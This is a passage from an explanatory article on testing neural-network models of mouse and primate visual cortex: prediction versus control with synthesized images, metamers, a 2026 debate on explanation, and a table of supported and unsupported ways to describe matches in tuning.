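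A match may also be weak evidence for a particular goal if different networks converge on the same representations anyway. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that networks trained on large and diverse datasets tend to do this. If brains do too, similarity is the default, and differences are more informative. Mineault lists several differences. Networks explain only about half of the variance in IT neurons, a figure that has changed little in ten years. Muzellec and Kar found it harder to predict network units from neurons than the reverse, which suggests that networks represent features the brain lacks. Units were easier to predict in networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images.

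### From prediction to control

Models that predict neurons equally well can have different hidden tuning, as the digital twins showed. They can also predict different responses to images outside the usual test set. Suppose two models both predict that a neuron's response rises in proportion to contrast up to 0.5, but only one predicts that it levels off above that. Distinguishing the models requires a high-contrast image, because their predictions are the same for photographs with lower contrast. Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), a Q&A with the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, discusses this strategy of provoking disagreement.

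In October 2026, Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues used it on monkeys, as described in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). They started with leading models that appeared to predict visual responses equally well. They used each model to synthesize a series of images predicted to drive a neuron at 11 different firing rates, some far beyond its normal range. They then showed the images to monkeys while recording from their neurons. The models differed in how precisely their images controlled the firing.

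Controlling neural responses with synthesized images is a harder test of a model than predicting responses, because the images it generates can expose errors that photographs rarely reveal. The same experiment could test contrast tuning in mice. A digital twin could generate a series of gratings meant to raise a neuron's response in equal steps, and the recorded responses would show whether the twin has the right contrast curve. But control cannot show which twin has the right hidden units, because two twins that differ only by a rotation of those units make the same predictions for every image. They would therefore synthesize the same images and do equally well.

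Metamers are physically different images that produce the same response in a model. If people or neurons respond differently to them, the model is insensitive to a difference that matters to the visual system. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) notes that such images have revealed discrepancies with human recognition that prediction benchmarks may miss. In a mouse experiment, one could synthesize an image that produces the same response in a twin as a grating does, then check whether the neurons also respond the same way to both.

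### The 2026 debate about explanation

Researchers disagree about whether good prediction leads to an explanation of the brain. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this question, and whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body, in an exchange published in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November 2026. They planned to continue the debate four days later at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Washington. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in foundation models of the brain, which are networks trained on large amounts of neural data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building one in 2026.

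In the debate, Mineault argued that researchers should expect capable networks and brains to converge by default and should treat the divergences as central to their research. On this view, a failed match in contrast tuning could be more useful than a successful match in orientation tuning, if the failure isn't due to noise or mismatched stimuli.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* makes a general case for including the body, emphasizing feedback, biomechanics and modularity as features of animal intelligence. Mouse V1 offers some support, since eye and head position influence many of its neurons when the animal moves freely. The body matters less for tuning measured in a head-fixed mouse looking at gratings, though running and arousal still affect the responses.

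The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* attributes the success of predictive models to collective activity patterns that are similar across individuals and that researchers can recover from entirely different subsets of neurons. If that is right, a model can predict well by learning these patterns, so its success is weak evidence that any of its units resembles a neuron.

### Describing a match accurately

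Some of the disagreement is about whether to call AI models "model organisms". Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes treating them as model organisms that researchers can perturb and evolve. The Transmitter's *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (2026) objects that this usage may distort funding priorities and disregards the explanatory power of shared evolutionary history. The objection is a strong one for tuning, because common ancestry may explain a match between mouse and monkey neurons but cannot explain one between a mouse neuron and a network unit.

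A careful description of a match specifies the kind of network, where researchers measured the tuning, and which measure they used. The examples below apply this to the findings on mouse vision and to two hypothetical results.

| Evidence | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues' gratings | "Encoder outputs of digital twins had a mean gOSI of 0.297 after subtraction of the minimum." | "Networks trained to see develop the orientation tuning of mouse V1." |
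| MouseNet before and after training | "Training on photographs brought the network's orientation selectivity closer to that of neurons pooled across mouse visual areas." | "MouseNet's V1 works like mouse V1." |
| Wang and colleagues' test of predicted neurons | "Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest predicted selectivity, predicted and recorded preferred orientations differed by a median of 4 degrees." | "The network contains the mouse's orientation-selective neurons." |
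| A good Naka–Rushton fit to a curve that levels off | "The unit's response saturates, and the function describes it well." | "The unit performs divisive normalization." |
| Hypothetical: removing tuned units lowers accuracy more than removing random ones | "The network relies on these units for this task, under this method of removal." | "These units are the network's orientation detectors." |
| Hypothetical: a property appears under one training goal and not under three others | "The result supports the idea that a similar demand shaped this property in mice." | "Mouse V1 evolved to perform this task." |
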